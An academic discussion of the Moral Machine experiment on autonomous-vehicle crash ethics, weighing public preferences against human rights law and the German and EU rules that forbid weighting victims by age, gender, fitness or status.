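In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), a reply to the Moral Machine experiment, the bioethicist John Harris rejects every stage of the reasoning he attributes to the experiment's supporters. As he reads them, they want to discover what public morality prefers, treat that as public agreement, and treat the agreement as moral permission to program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

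The step from agreement to permission is the weakest. A pedestrian whom the car hits because of her age may have been outvoted or never asked, and other people can't consent on her behalf. Majorities already impose risks on people who object. For example, a speed limit of 50 instead of 30 kilometres an hour will kill some pedestrians who voted for the lower limit. But a rule to hit the older person specifies in advance who will be harmed, which a speed limit doesn't do. Even if a vote can justify a speed limit, it may not be able to justify a rule like that.

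Human rights law makes this objection more specific. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and permits intentional killing only in a few circumstances, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Article 14 requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, social origin or "other status". Together they suggest that a state may not approve a car programmed to sacrifice one category of people whenever it has to choose, however many citizens want it to. If cars were programmed to spare the young, for example, an old man would lose whatever chance he had of being spared in an unavoidable crash where the other person was young.

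The argument from chances needs some care because ordinary crashes don't give everyone a 50% chance of survival. A car that stays on course kills whoever is in front of it. A rule to save the larger group also leaves a person standing alone with no chance against two others. If losing all chance of survival were enough to make a rule unlawful, this rule would be unlawful too. The rule about age differs because it attaches the risk to a kind of person. Nobody is always in the smaller group, but the rule about age would favor every younger pedestrian over a man of 80 for the rest of his life.

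Age is still the hardest case, because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old at some point. A man of 80 would have had the extra protection of a rule favouring children when he was eight, and he might be better off over his lifetime with the rule than without it. This kind of argument doesn't work for gender or ethnicity. It also wouldn't persuade people who are already old when the rule takes effect, and it doesn't settle whether a state may trade one person's right to life against another's. But it is a better reason to favour children than the fact that most people do.

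### Using opinion without obeying it

Public opinion still matters, even to someone who thinks the public is wrong about ethics. As Awad and colleagues pointed out, people who dislike the rules can refuse to use AVs. However, this argument uses people's answers to predict their behaviour, so it needs data on which cars they would buy, ride in or tolerate on their street. Their choices about whom to spare in an illustrated dilemma are a poor substitute for that data.

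A regulator also has reason to know about opinions it intends to reject. If most people want cars to protect children first and the law forbids it, officials will have to explain the law after the first crash in which a car hits a child and spares an adult. They will explain it better if they know how strongly people disagree with it, and why.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that policymakers can't directly apply the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment, but shouldn't disregard them either. Reflective equilibrium is a method in which people adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The collective version uses survey results as one input.

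Of the preferences found in the Moral Machine, the one for saving more lives would probably survive such a process, because it appears in every survey format and fits a principle that many ethical theories share, that each death is a loss. The preference for saving high-status people would not survive, because it conflicts with the principle that lives have equal value, and people abandon it when they can choose equal treatment. The outcome for age would be less clear, since the survey results conflict with one another and so do the principles.

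In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the same method with referendums, using the example of whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their care. They find that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's votes. The Moral Machine has the same weakness because it recorded no reasons. The main risk of the method is that whoever chooses the principles can choose the outcome. If a committee discards every preference it dislikes, the survey adds only an appearance of public support. Publishing the principles before collecting the data would make this harder.

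### What the law has already decided

European lawmakers have already made the choice for some of the Moral Machine's factors. Germany's 2017 ethics code came first. Its rule 9 bans distinguishing between victims by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also says that the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

The code was only advice, but Germany made its central point binding in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles. Under section 1e, such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The EU's regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) contains a similar ban, and also forbids giving the protection of people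 inside the vehicle priority over the protection of people outside it.

The table compares the nine factors with these rules. The AMCEs are the worldwide figures, rounded.

| Preference | Human AMCE | Position under the German and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | Required |
| More lives over fewer | 0.5 | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| Young over old | 0.5 | Prohibited |
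| Law-abiding over law-breaking pedestrians | 0.35 | Not mentioned |
| High over low status | 0.35 | Prohibited, if status is a personal characteristic |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | Prohibited |
| Women over men | 0.1 | Prohibited |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Passengers may not come first |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.1 | Not mentioned |

A vehicle would obey these rules if it always spared humans over animals and ignored age, gender, fitness and status. Even if it matched human opinion on everything else, its distance would be about 0.8. A carmaker could reduce that distance only by training the vehicle to break the law. Anyone using the benchmark in Europe should therefore leave these five factors out of the distance. Separate tests should check that the vehicle always puts humans before animals, and that changing a person's age, gender, fitness or status does not change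 its choice.

That test has to separate two uses of the same information. A car may need to recognise a child so that it can slow down sooner, because children are more likely to run into the road. Here the car uses age to predict movement. The rules forbid using age to choose a victim, which a car would do if it gave the child's life more weight once a crash was unavoidable. The two uses can look alike in practice, since a car that gives children more room also exposes whoever is on its other side to more risk. Neither the German act nor the EU regulation defines where prediction ends and weighting begins.

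Human data are still relevant to questions that the rules leave open. Crossing against a red light is an action, so it may not count as a personal characteristic, and a regulator could reasonably ask the public whether a car should give less protection to someone who does it. The rules also don't say how many people must be in danger before a car may swerve towards someone who was safe. Nor do they say how much extra risk a passenger should bear to give a cyclist more room, a question that arises on every trip and on which the Moral Machine collected no data.
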